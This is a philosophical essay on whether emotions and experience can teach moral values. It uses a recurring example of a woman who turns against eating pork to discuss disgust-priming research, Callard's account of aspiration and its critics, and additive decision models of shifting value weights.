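If Tappolet and Döring are right, Ruth's revulsion may be her way of perceiving that the crate is bad. She would have learned something without receiving factual information or drawing an inference, and Hume would have been wrong to contrast feeling with discovery. (Knowing what it is like to have a feeling is another matter, and she could learn that from a feeling that was wrong about the crate.)

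The comparison with eyesight is imperfect. Someone who knows the dog has no teeth and still fears its bite seems a little irrational, while nobody is irrational for still seeing the measured lines as unequal. Michael Brady bases an objection on a related difference, that people can ask for reasons for an emotion. Ruth can only explain how eyes work if someone asks why the crate looks grey to her, but if they ask why it revolts her, she can answer that the sow can't turn round. The sow's confinement is then her reason for thinking the crate bad, and it would be a reason even if she felt nothing. If the revulsion were itself the reason, she could justify being revolted by pointing out that she was revolted.

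Brady thinks that an emotion captures a person's attention and keeps it on the object, which prompts her to look for reasons, but that the emotion is not itself one of those reasons. This fits Ruth's case well. Her revulsion might have kept her thinking about crates for a week, until she took seriously some facts she had passed over for years. The revulsion would then have helped her learn without being evidence of anything. We would also expect her view to outlast the revulsion, since she would still have the reasons.

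A defender of the perceptual view can reply that a fire alarm is evidence of a fire as well as a prompt to look for one. Similarly, an experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can name a symptom. Her colleagues are right to treat her unease as evidence, because the patients she worried about in the past so often turned out to be ill. Ruth has no such record, because no later examination could show whether it was wrong to eat a pig. She can check her feelings only against other moral judgements, so the nurse's case doesn't show that moral feelings are evidence.

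### Disgust from an unrelated source

If feelings can be mere causes of moral judgements, a feeling unrelated to an act should be able to change what someone thinks of it. Psychologists have tested this mostly with disgust. Landy and Goodwin explain that disgust is convenient because something like a maggot can cause it in people who don't think anyone has done wrong. People are usually angry because they think someone has done wrong, so an experimenter who makes them angry may already have changed their moral views.

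In the earliest published experiment, from 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants then judged the same misdeeds more harshly when the description included their word. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues reported similar effects from a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, a written memory of something disgusting, and a film clip in which an addict digs through a public toilet for his drugs. The last three affected only participants who tended to notice their own bodily states.

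A participant who judged a politician more harshly because of the word "often" learned nothing about him. Such effects don't seem to be large. If they were, Ruth would have to wonder whether her view came from a bad smell at the butcher's. Landy and Goodwin combined 50 studies, 19 of them unpublished, and found that disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 14, that is about 1.5 points.

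Even this estimate may be too high. The average was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers had trouble publishing studies that found no effect. The results of small studies vary widely by chance, but they should fall evenly on both sides of the average. Landy and Goodwin found too many on the high side. They applied a standard correction, which added ten missing studies on the low side, and the estimate fell to −0.01 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). They also point out that people seated at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put them there. If so, some of their harshness comes from moral disapproval and not from disgust.

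Most of these studies concerned acts that people already thought wrong. Ruth used to think eating meat was fine, so experiments on innocent acts come closer to her case. Landy and Goodwin found only 13 of those and call the evidence from them preliminary. Disgust made people judge the acts 0.21 standard deviations more harshly, but the unpublished studies again showed a smaller effect, which could easily be due to chance.

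In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz tested whether a bitter taste makes moral judgments harsher. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water, and asked them to judge six stories, including one about a man who eats his dead dog and one about a politician who takes bribes. Those who had the bitter drink judged more harshly than those who had water, by 1.09 standard deviations. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants. An effect of the original size would have produced a gap of about 15 points on their 100-point scale, but the average ratings were 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after fruit punch.

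The bitter drink did disgust people, who rated it 5.84 out of 7 for disgustingness. Among participants who had no idea what the experiment was about, the averages for the bitter drink and fruit punch were similar, at 72.42 and 72.15, and both were higher than the 67.90 for water. Ghelfi and colleagues conclude that if the drinks had any effect, it may have come from drinking something with a flavour.

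Other replications have also failed. Schnall and two other colleagues had reported that people judged less harshly if they washed their hands after the toilet scene. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports a repeat of that study with a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. According to Landy and Goodwin, it found no difference. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two more studies, with a total of 1,412 participants, in which disgust did not make judgements harsher, even among people who were especially sensitive to their bodies.

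A more recent review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reaches a different conclusion. It combined 101 studies and put the effect of disgust on moral judgement at 0.40 standard deviations. But it included only published work, and 49 of its studies were correlational, many of them comparing people who are easily disgusted with people who aren't. Easily disgusted people do tend to condemn more, and *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.23 across more than 72,000 participants. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations between groups, so correlational studies could account for much of the gap between the two reviews.

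A correlation between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation doesn't show that disgust causes the condemnation, because easily disgusted people may react strongly to most things. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2017) reports that they also make more extreme judgements about competence and beauty, and that people who are sensitive to other feelings make more extreme moral judgements too.

The experiments therefore give Ruth little reason to suspect that the smell at the butcher's influenced her judgment. We can learn less from them about revulsion at the crate itself, because the experimenters deliberately used disgust unrelated to the acts people were judging. Feelings about an act may matter more, though beliefs can outweigh them. In another experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe, people considered cases in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Their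 beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their answers better than the strength of their disgust and sympathy did.

### Patients who feel less

Other evidence comes from people who have lost certain feelings. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eye sockets needed for normal emotions. All six showed weak bodily reactions to upsetting pictures. Five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder losses. Their general intelligence was largely normal, and earlier research suggested that patients like them still know society's moral rules.

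The researchers compared the patients with twelve healthy people and twelve people who had brain damage elsewhere, using 50 short scenarios. The three groups gave similar answers when the scenario had no moral content or involved a less emotional harm, such as diverting a runaway trolley. They also agreed about eight "low-conflict" cases of direct harm. For example, everyone in the patient group refused to abandon a baby to avoid caring for it.

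The groups differed over 13 "high-conflict" cases, such as smothering one's baby to save several people. The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If a healthy person would say yes half the time, a patient would say yes about 82 per cent of the time. Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgements about cases like these.

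They propose that the patients, who lack the usual horror, fall back on rules they know, such as a rule in favour of saving more lives and a rule against harming people. This accounts for the low-conflict cases, where both rules support the same choice. But to explain why the patients follow the rule about saving lives when the two conflict, one has to add that the rule against harm gets much of its force from feeling.

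Results from the Ultimatum Game complicate this account. In the game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about her winnings would accept a small share, but patients with this kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Koenigs and colleagues propose that the damage weakens concern for others but also makes anger harder to control, so insulting offers provoke the patients. This may well be true, but it means that the patients don't simply have less emotion, and a theory that allows either too little feeling or too much as an explanation is hard to refute.

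The scenarios also ended with the question "Would you … in order to …?", so the patients reported what they would do, and a person can be willing to do something she thinks is wrong. Saying yes more often doesn't make someone a utilitarian either, since utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone's welfare and these patients had trouble caring about other people's. There were also only six patients. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues warned that the findings could not predict how people would act in real situations.

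The low-conflict cases pose a problem for the view that condemning an act is always a feeling about it. The patients refused to abandon the baby as firmly as anyone else, although they presumably felt much less at the thought. A follower of Hume can say that they still felt enough to condemn the act, or that they were only reporting what other people think, but either claim would need evidence.

None of this settles whether feelings teach people anything. The patients may have seen the smothering case more clearly because horror no longer distorted their view, or they may have lost the ability to see what is wrong with smothering a child. Their answers are consistent with both interpretations. Experiments with drugs that alter people's aversion to harm face the same problem. Ruth also cannot apply a simple rule that feelings interfere with concern for the greater good, because horror at smothering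 one child works against saving more people, whereas her pity works in favour of a very large number of animals.

### When a feeling tracks something

The test for M's new view of D also works for feelings. A feeling tracks something if it varies with the features that matter and not with those that don't. The disgust experiments tested only whether people's judgements respond to features that don't matter, such as a drink or the word "often". Judging by the larger studies, they mostly don't. But a feeling that never changed would also ignore those features, so Ruth's feeling must also respond to the features that matter if it is to track anything.

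Suppose a woman feels revulsion at 80 per cent of the pens in which pigs suffer badly and at 10 per cent of the pens in which they don't. Her revulsion at a new pen is then eight times as likely if the pigs there suffer badly. By Bayes's rule, feeling it should move her from even odds that they do to odds of 8 to 1. Now suppose she has a stomach bug and feels revulsion at 90 per cent of pens, whether or not the pigs suffer badly. Her revulsion is then no evidence of suffering, and her odds should stay even.

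Disgust would probably do badly on this test even when Ruth is well. Landy and Goodwin list bodily waste, decay, filth and insects among its usual triggers. A pig wallowing happily in a muddy field might therefore disgust her more than one standing motionless in a clean steel crate. Pity should do better because it normally responds to suffering, though it also responds to large eyes and small size.

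To apply the test, someone has to decide which features matter, and that is itself a moral question. Ruth can avoid part of this difficulty by using a standard she accepted before she changed her mind. She always granted that the animals' suffering counted for something and never thought that the packaging did. So she can check whether her pity grows with the suffering and stays the same when only the packaging changes, without assuming that her new view is correct. If her pity passes, it tracks suffering, but she still wouldn't know how much the suffering should count against the taste of bacon, because someone whose pity was always half as strong would also pass.

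## Learning what something is worth through experience

Ruth has never lived in a crate, so there may be something about living in one that no description could have taught her. Philosophers usually discuss this kind of knowledge using a story from Frank Jackson's paper *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982).

### Mary and the tomato

Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She studies colour vision from black-and-white books and a black-and-white television until she knows every physical fact about it, including what happens in the brain of someone looking at a tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato for herself. She seems to learn something, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts about experience are not physical facts, since Mary already knew all of those. He later gave up this conclusion, but philosophers still disagree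 about what Mary gains. There are three main accounts:

- She learns a new fact, about how red looks to people who see it. This was Jackson's original view.
- She gains an ability. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought that Mary can now recognise, remember and imagine red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle can now do something new. She has not found out anything further about the world.
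- She gains acquaintance. On Earl Conee's view, Mary comes to know the experience itself, as someone who has read everything about Venice comes to know Venice by going there. This need not involve a new fact or a new skill.

Imagine Nora, who has never been able to feel pain. She has read all the physiology, she knows that people and pigs scream when something hurts them, and she eats bacon. Then a new drug lets her feel pain, and she burns her hand on a pan.

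If Nora learns a new fact, she had been missing information about suffering. If she now turns against factory farms, defenders of fixed values could explain her change in the same way they explain the change in the Ruth who doubted that animals suffer. The information would be unusual, though, because Nora couldn't pass it on to anyone who had never felt pain.

If she gains an ability, she has no new information, but she can now imagine a sow's pain, which she could previously only describe. She could not have carried out Brandt's test before the burn, because it requires a person to picture the facts vividly. If she gains acquaintance, she now knows suffering itself, which she previously only had beliefs about. It is less clear why acquaintance alone should change her view of farms, unless feeling pain shows her how bad it is.

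On all three accounts Nora has learned something, because she has a better grasp of pain, but she may not have learned anything about its value. Mary doesn't discover that red is good by seeing it, whereas the awfulness of pain seems to be part of what it is like, so Nora could plausibly say that she now knows why people want it to stop. This is about the strongest case there is for learning a value through experience. But it doesn't teach her that a pig's pain should matter to her, since a torturer who has suffered himself also knows what pain is like and may use that knowledge to hurt people more.

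Ruth has always been able to feel pain, but she might also have experienced something like being in a crate. Suppose she broke her pelvis last winter and spent six weeks in bed, unable to turn over. She learned nothing about pigs, but she may have learned something about confinement that she couldn't have got from reading. It's uncertain how far this applies to a sow, because Ruth knew roughly when she would get up again, which must have helped, and she has never felt a sow's urge to build a nest.

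### Experiences that change what a person cares about

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways a new experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches her what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Someone who tastes durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for the first time learns what it tastes like, but usually goes on with her life as before. Having a child is commonly both epistemically and personally transformative.

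This makes it hard to decide rationally whether to have one. Suppose a woman thinks that parenthood would go well with probability 0.8 and badly with probability 0.2. If v and w are the values of these outcomes to her, then

expected value of having a child = 0.8v + 0.2w

She can estimate the probabilities from other people's lives. Paul argues that she can't fill in v and w, because they depend on what being a parent would be like for her. Even if she could, they might change once she had the child. Perhaps her freedom is worth 10 to her now and a child 4, but after the birth her freedom would be worth 2 and the child 30. She should then stay childless according to her present preferences but have the child according to the ones she would acquire.

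Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that any advice in such a case would arbitrarily favour one set of preferences over the other. Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, describes Paul's suggested solution, that the woman might have a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences. Callard objects that such a preference would give her exactly the same reason to emigrate as to have a child.

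Learning what something is like and coming to care about it are separate changes, even when one experience produces both. The other patients on Ruth's ward may have learned what it is like to lie still for weeks and still kept eating bacon when they went home. The experience may have helped change Ruth's view, but we need to know why it affected her and not them. Perhaps she thought of the sows while she lay there, or already cared more about animals.

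A person can start or stop caring about something without learning anything relevant to it, as when a mourner loses her taste for company. A new mother's satisfaction with her choice to have a child doesn't show that the choice was right, because she judges it by preferences she acquired when she became a mother. Had she stayed childless, she might have been just as satisfied.

### Callard's music student

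Ruth did not choose her accident, and Paul's examples each involve a single decision. Callard is interested in people who work for months or years to come to care about something. She calls this aspiration and thinks it is a rational way to acquire a value.

Valuing something, in Callard's sense, takes more than believing it is valuable. She borrows Samuel Scheffler's account, in which a person who values opera believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving reasons to act, and feels that these responses are warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable but doesn't value it. Someone who does value it might travel to Bayreuth at great expense to hear it. Ruth may likewise have believed for years that animals matter without valuing them.

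Some deliberate changes of this kind are what Callard calls self-cultivation rather than aspiration. She was once a vegetarian, but on a visit to relatives in Hungary she kept having to refuse the food they had cooked. She decided that a good guest would eat it, and then that a good guest would enjoy it, so she set out to enjoy meat. This was self-cultivation because she already valued hospitality and could see exactly what the change was for. Her taste for meat was a derived value, since it came from her valuing hospitality. Her doctorate in classics was aspiration, because when she began it in her early twenties she had only a vague idea of what she would gain. She translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, all to find out what was good about the subject and to come to care about it.

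Agnes Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, gives two such students names. Brad only wants a good grade, and he would be happy to get it without coming to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would reject any shortcut that left her as indifferent to music as before. She doesn't love music yet. She promises herself chocolate for listening a little longer, and she can't explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of the class.

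Callard thinks Jane listens to the symphony for a single reason with two sides, which Callard calls proleptic, meaning anticipatory. One side appeals to Jane as she is now, and it might be the grade or the chocolate. The other side is the value of music, which Jane can see only dimly and will see properly once she has become the person she is trying to be. Jane would overstate her love of music if she said she listened "because music is worth listening to", and she would sound like Brad if she said "for the grade". Callard thinks Jane can't simply give both reasons either, because that would describe a music lover who also happened to want a grade.

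#### Why Callard calls this learning

Callard told her interviewer, Richard Marshall, that neither outside forces nor decisions explain how people come by their values, though both explanations are tempting. The first leaves out the work Jane does in coming to love music. The second fails because Jane can't make an informed decision to love music until she knows what there is to love, and by then she would already love it.

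What Jane does looks more like studying. She practises, looks to people who understand music better, and tries to get things right before she quite knows what would be right. She can also fail, for example by coming to love only the sight of herself in a concert hall, just as a student of French can fail by learning only to imitate the accent. She is moving from an inadequate grasp of a value to an adequate one, in the terms of Callard's *Self-Creation and Responsibility*.

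The comparison with studying also separates aspiration from other ways of changing one's own desires. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* gives the example of someone who takes a drug to reduce her craving for cigarettes. She does so for something she already wants, such as her health, whereas Jane listens to music for the sake of the love of music she is trying to acquire. Jane also differs from the listener in Stigler and Becker's theory, who wants musical appreciation just as much at the start as at the end and only gets better at producing it.

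#### Why existing desires aren't supposed to be enough

Jane already has some desire to appreciate music. Callard argues that this desire can explain why she tries to satisfy it but not why she tries to strengthen it. If she wanted ten minutes of music a day, she could listen for that long and stop. Satisfying all her present desires might even lead her away from music. Hartman, in his review *Aspiration*, notes that another course in psychology could suit a student like Jane much better. If psychology is worth 7 to her now and music 3, she should choose psychology according to decision theory.

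Jane is embarrassed that she needs grades to get her to listen to music. Callard describes this dissatisfaction as an attempt to acquire a desire, not as one more desire. She denies that it can be captured by adding a further desire to the calculation, namely Jane's desire to desire music more. Callard compares Jane to an arrow in flight. In Callard's view, a list of the arrow's position at every instant leaves out the fact that it is moving. A list of what Jane wants at each moment would leave out her progress in the same way.

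In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) concludes that Jane's reason isn't internal in Williams's sense, because it isn't rooted in motives she already has. But Williams left the limits of deliberation vague, so a follower of his might count Jane's listening as part of deliberation.

A deeper puzzle remains, which Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts from Galen Strawson:

1. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she was committed to it all along, and it isn't really new.
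2. If it doesn't follow from them, it isn't her own doing that she came to have it.
3. So nobody can give herself a really new value.

Callard answers that in aspiration the later Jane sets the standard, and the earlier Jane tries to live up to her. This reverses the usual view, in which the earlier Jane sets a goal and the later Jane succeeds if she meets it. The earlier Jane's thoughts and desires may still be what cause the later Jane to exist, but to know whether they were on the right track, we have to compare them with what the later Jane understands.

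Whether Ruth was an aspirant depends on how she changed. Her six weeks in bed wouldn't count, because she wasn't trying to value anything. But perhaps she had a friend whose concern for animals she admired and didn't share. She suspected she was missing something, so for a year she stopped each morning by a field of pigs and tried to look at them as her friend did. Callard mentions someone who stops eating meat "from growing distaste" as a hard case. Callard's criterion is whether the person changes in response to what they take to be reasons. By that criterion, the change was Ruth's own work if she could give a reason for coming to feel the distaste, rather than merely finding herself feeling it.

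### Could Jane simply be interested in music?

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, finds Callard's music student hard to recognise. Ordinary students take a music class because they have heard something they liked and are curious to hear more, or because they see that other people get more out of music than they do. These are good reasons, and a student can state them on the first day. She doesn't yet know everything music has to offer, but that doesn't mean she needs a special kind of reason to take the class. Someone who has eaten a good stew in a restaurant doesn't know how to make it, but wanting to make it at home is enough to explain why he looks for a recipe.

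Callard allows that her student has a partial grasp of the value of music. Wolfson objects that this grasp is missing from her explanation of the student's reason, which consists of a reason the student already has, such as the grade, and a reason the student doesn't have yet. He thinks the student seems puzzling only because Callard describes her as taking so little pleasure in music. If we take the description literally, the student feels guilty for not liking something she believes to be good. That is also an ordinary, slightly sad reason to take a class, and it has more to do with the student than with music.

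Katsafanas has similar doubts and gives an example from his own life. He used to hate running, though he liked being outside, clearing his head and having a challenge. He made himself continue, and as running became easier he began to enjoy things about it that he hadn't noticed before, such as persisting despite pain. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. No single desire explains this change, but Katsafanas doubts that one must. He had enough reasons to run at every stage, and he acquired more over the years.

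Jane's reasons don't simply add up, but he also denies that this means she needs a special reason. A good tennis player wants to win and wants opponents who might beat him. He could win by playing children, or make the game harder by putting stones in his socks, but neither would satisfy him because his two wishes combine into a wish for strong but beatable opponents. Nobody finds this mysterious. Jane also can't say exactly what she is after, but people rarely understand their goals completely. Someone arguing with a friend about who was at fault may not notice that he is jealous, but he is still arguing intentionally.

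Callard's 2017 essay considers the objection that a weak appreciation of music is enough to explain the student's progress. She replies that this appreciation supports the student only as "the spongy mud of a swamp" supports someone standing in it. She accepts that a metaphor won't convince a stubborn opponent, so she offers the example of a university education. Good students are trying to find out for themselves what is worth wanting. This makes them different from small children, whose teachers would decide what was good for them, and from informed shoppers, who would know what they wanted before they arrived.

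This is a convincing picture of students, but it doesn't show that they act on a special kind of reason. Wolfson's curious listener isn't a child or an informed shopper either, and when Katsafanas started running, he didn't know what he would come to like about it. The critics seem to be right on this point, but their examples still leave room for learning. Wolfson cites Myles Burnyeat, who thought that learning to enjoy something isn't sharply distinct from learning that it is enjoyable, and that a person learns in the full sense that skiing is enjoyable only by trying it and coming to enjoy it. So even if Callard is wrong about proleptic reasons, she could still be right that people learn the value of things through practice.

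People can find it hard to tell whether they are learning in this way. Thomason (2019), in *Review of "Aspiration"*, imagines trying to like yoga. In the early weeks she might not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and her friends might wonder too, since people are supposed to like yoga. Callard distinguishes trying from pretending, but Thomason doubts that aspirants can always tell which they are doing. If all Ruth's new friends are vegetarians, Ruth might spend months unsure whether she has begun to care about pigs or has only learned to talk as if she does.

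### Learning to be cruel

Some people work just as hard to acquire terrible values. Viktor is fifteen when he joins a gang whose members enjoy humiliating people. At first it sickens him. But he admires the older members, suspects that they see something he can't, and is ashamed of being soft. He makes himself watch, then rewards himself with a drink. His mentors correct him when he is clumsy. After two years he can tell a subtle humiliation from a crude one, and he enjoys it for its own sake. He now thinks he was failing to see something when it sickened him.

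Viktor seems to match Jane at every stage. He had a vague idea of a value, was dissatisfied with his own responses, and now meets the standard he was trying to reach. This raises the question of whether he has learned what cruelty is worth.

Callard's answer is no, because "you cannot learn what is not the case". Nobody can learn that Paris is in Spain, although someone could come to believe it. She thinks nobody can aspire to be a gangster either, because there is no value there to grasp. In her view, anyone who seems to do so is really ambitious, meaning that he is pursuing something he already understands, such as money or power. Some gangsters are like that, but Viktor wanted a new pleasure for its own sake and didn't understand it when he started.

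Callard can deny that Viktor has learned anything about value only because cruelty isn't valuable, since nothing in the steps he went through distinguishes him from Jane. In the 2017 essay she says she is assuming that all the changes she discusses are for the better. Wolfson points out that "value" can mean either whatever a person values or what is actually valuable. In the first sense, the Mafia's code of silence is a value, and Viktor has acquired one too. In the second, we have to know that music is worth loving before we can say that Jane has learned to value it.

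The same difficulty applies to the later self's authority. The later Viktor approves of everything that led to him and pities his earlier self. If being later were enough to give him authority, his earlier disgust would have been a mistake. Callard can avoid this by giving authority only to later selves who have grasped something real, but then Jane's later approval of her progress doesn't show that she has.

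Viktor did learn what it is like to enjoy another person's humiliation, much as Mary learned what it is like to see red. He can also read fear in a face that would have looked calm to him before. Jane likewise learned what an experience is like and gained a skill, which lets her hear a theme return in a different key. A teacher could test these skills, but neither student's skill shows that its object is worth caring about.

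There may be other ways to tell them apart without assuming the answer, but the shame and pressure in Viktor's training don't seem to be enough. Shame and pressure are poor guides to what is valuable, yet children often learn the piano under pressure and some grow up to love it. A gentle and patient gang might also have taught Viktor just as well.

A better test is whether Viktor had to stop noticing something. Before he joined the gang, he treated his victims' distress as a reason to stop. To enjoy humiliating them, he had to stop treating it that way, or even come to see it as part of the fun. He therefore has a reason to distrust his new view, by a standard he once accepted. Jane didn't have to ignore anything she had cared about. The test isn't decisive, because some training rightly makes people less sensitive. A medical student learns not to feel faint when she cuts into a patient,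 but she still gives the anaesthetic, so she still treats pain as a reason to act even when it no longer upsets her.

The test doesn't help with values that are worthless but harmless. Suppose Viktor had joined a club that ranked bottle tops by how they sound when they fall. After two years of practice, he might come to love the sound of a good one without having to ignore anyone's distress. If we say that he has learned he can enjoy bottle tops, and that perhaps any harmless enjoyment is worth something, then nothing harmless that people can learn to enjoy is worthless, and loving music is an achievement only in the sense that loving bottle tops is.

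Thomason worries that Callard is too quick to deny that people are aspiring when she can't see the point of what they pursue. Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band, Motörhead, to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. The band could work at this for years by playing faster and turning up its amplifiers. Many people would see no value in it, and Callard would have to decide whether those people were right before she could say whether Motörhead was aspiring to anything.

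The same problem arises with meat. Ruth spent her year beside the field trying to care about pigs, and now thinks that eating them is wrong. Her cousin Clara, a lifelong vegetarian, married a pig farmer and spent the same year trying to share his pride in a good ham. She now thinks that eating pigs is all right. Each of them had someone to learn from, struggled with her old feelings, and feels that she used to be missing something. At most one of them has learned the truth about whether eating meat is wrong, and we can't tell which from how hard each of them tried.

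## What it means for the weights of values to shift

Both cousins could say that the weights of their values shifted. For Ruth, a pig's suffering came to count for more against the pleasure of eating pork, and for Clara it came to count for less. Decision theorists have made the metaphor of weighing precise enough that a claim about someone's weights can turn out to be false.

### The additive model

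In the simplest model, an option has a score on each consideration. A person multiplies each score by the weight she gives that consideration and adds up the results:

value of an option = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

Suppose Ruth cares only about taste and suffering. A pork dish scores 4 for taste, compared with what she would otherwise eat, and causes 2 units of suffering, which count against it. Its value to her is

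4 × (weight on taste) − 2 × (weight on suffering)

and going without it is worth 0. Let r be her weight on suffering divided by her weight on taste. She eats the dish while r is below 2 and refuses it once r is above 2.

Ruth's choices about these meals depend only on the ratio of her weight on suffering to her weight on taste. If both weights doubled, she would eat what she ate before. Tripling her weight on suffering has the same effect on these meals as cutting her weight on taste to a third, although in the first case she has come to care more about pigs and in the second she has lost interest in food. A third consideration, such as money, can help to tell these two changes apart. If she has lost interest in food, she should be less willing to pay extra for good bread. If she cares more about suffering, she should be willing to pay as much for bread as before and more for eggs from hens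 that live outdoors. This comparison assumes that money matters to her as much as it did before.

When Ruth stops eating the pork dish, we learn only that r has crossed 2. It may have risen from 0.1 to 10, or from 1.99 to 2.01. A change that looks like a conversion to her friends may therefore be a tiny change in her weights, while a rise from 0.1 to 1.9 would have gone unnoticed at this meal. To find out more, we have to offer her other meals:

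| Meal | Taste | Suffering | She refuses it if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pork dish | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Feast | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sandwich | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

If she refuses the pork dish but eats the feast, r is between 2 and 2.5. If she refuses the feast but eats the sandwich, no single r fits both choices, because the first requires r to be above 2.5 and the second requires it to be below 1.5. She may have changed her mind between the meals, or made a careless choice. But if she keeps choosing this way, she isn't trading taste against suffering at a fixed rate, and it is wrong to say that her weight on suffering went up. She might instead have a limit, and refuse any meal that causes more than 3 units of suffering, however good it tastes.

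### Changes in weight and changes in score

*A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel 2025) summarises several ways in which values change, which Nicholas Rescher distinguished in a 1967 paper. People acquire new values and abandon old ones. The number of people in a society who hold a value can also grow or shrink, which Rescher called "redistribution". "Rescaling" moves a value up or down relative to others, "redeployment" extends it to new things, and "restandardization" changes the scale people use to assess whether they have achieved it.

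A rise in Ruth's r is a rescaling. But she could have stopped eating pork because of a redeployment, if her concern for suffering used to cover dogs and now covers pigs as well. Or she could have changed her standard. She used to think a pen was good enough if it was dry and the pig had food, and now she thinks a pig also needs room to turn round. In the additive model, both changes affect the dish's score for suffering and leave the weight alone. Suppose r was always 3, and the pork dish scores 4 for taste, which has a weight of 1. When the dish scored 1 for suffering, it was worth 4 − 3 = 1, and she ate it. If that score rises to 2, the dish is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and she refuses it.

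We could distinguish these changes by looking at Ruth's other choices. After a rescaling, she should also give up more of her own pleasures to spare her dog pain. After a redeployment from dogs to pigs, she should treat the dog as she always has. If her standard has changed, she should rank pens differently even when she is only judging which pig is better housed, not choosing a meal. Rescher's categories are useful for separating these possibilities, but calling the rise in r "rescaling" doesn't explain what caused it.

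### Dietrich and List's theorem

So far, the additive model is just an assumption about how Ruth's mind works. Dietrich and List derive a version of it from two simpler assumptions about salience. They describe each option by its position on several dimensions, only some of which affect a person's preferences. Their example is someone who chooses wine by whether it is red or white, sweet or dry, cheap or expensive. She may have heard about acidity and oak for years without caring about either. If she starts to care, her preferences can change even though she has learned nothing new about any bottle.

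Let S be the set of dimensions that are salient for a person at a given time. She has one ranking of the options for each possible S, though she is usually aware only of the ranking she has now. Dietrich and List assume two things about these rankings:

1. If two options are alike on every salient dimension, she is indifferent between them.
2. If another dimension becomes salient, her preference between two options can change only if they differ on that dimension.

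The proof requires only a weaker form of the second axiom. Under this form, if a person's preference between two options would change no matter which further dimensions became salient, the options must differ on at least one of those dimensions.

The theorem concerns people with at least three effective dimensions. A dimension is effective if she would prefer some options to others when it was the only salient one. The rankings of such a person satisfy both axioms if and only if each dimension j has a continuous value function vⱼ such that, for every S,

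she likes x at least as much as y exactly when Σ vⱼ(x) ≥ Σ vⱼ(y), adding over the dimensions in S

Each vⱼ combines the weight and the score that the simple model separates. Multiplying all the functions by the same positive number, or adding a constant to any of them, does not change the rankings, so choices again reveal only relative sizes.

Suppose the dimensions for Ruth are taste, price and suffering. For pork the three values are 5, −2 and −4, and for beans they are 2, −1 and 0. Her preference then depends on S as follows:

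| Salient dimensions | Pork | Beans | Ruth prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Taste | 5 | 2 | Pork |
| Price | −2 | −1 | Beans |
| Suffering | −4 | 0 | Beans |
| Taste, price | 3 | 1 | Pork |
| Taste, suffering | 1 | 2 | Beans |
| Price, suffering | −6 | −1 | Beans |
| All three | −1 | 1 | Beans |

She used to choose by taste and price, so she preferred pork. Then suffering became salient too, and she now prefers beans.

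If each of k dimensions may or may not be salient, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of salient dimensions. Without the axioms, a theorist might need a separate value function for each set. When k is 3, as it is for Ruth, that would mean eight functions, each taking all three dimensions into account. The theorem replaces these with k functions of one dimension each, so Ruth needs only three. With ten dimensions, 10 functions replace 1,024.

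Using three functions instead of eight unrelated rankings makes the theory easier to refute. A theorist who could choose each ranking separately could fit any change in Ruth's preferences by saying that a different set had become salient. With three functions, whatever he says about pork and beans commits him to predictions about other cases. For example, if Ruth inherits money and price stops being salient, she should still prefer beans. The second axiom also restricts which preferences can change. Beans and lentils cause equally little suffering, so if Ruth begins to prefer lentils in the same month that she turns against pork, the new salience of suffering can't be the whole explanation.

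#### What the additive form allows and excludes

The value functions don't have to be linear. Dietrich and List show that several standard forms of preference fit the theorem, including some that multiply the scores together, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. A nonlinear function can explain the choices of the Ruth who refused the feast and ate the sandwich. If she squares the units of suffering and multiplies the result by 0.7, the feast is worth 10 − 0.7 × 4² = −1.2 and the sandwich 3 − 0.7 × 2² = 0.2. Her choices make sense if doubling the suffering more than doubles how much it matters.

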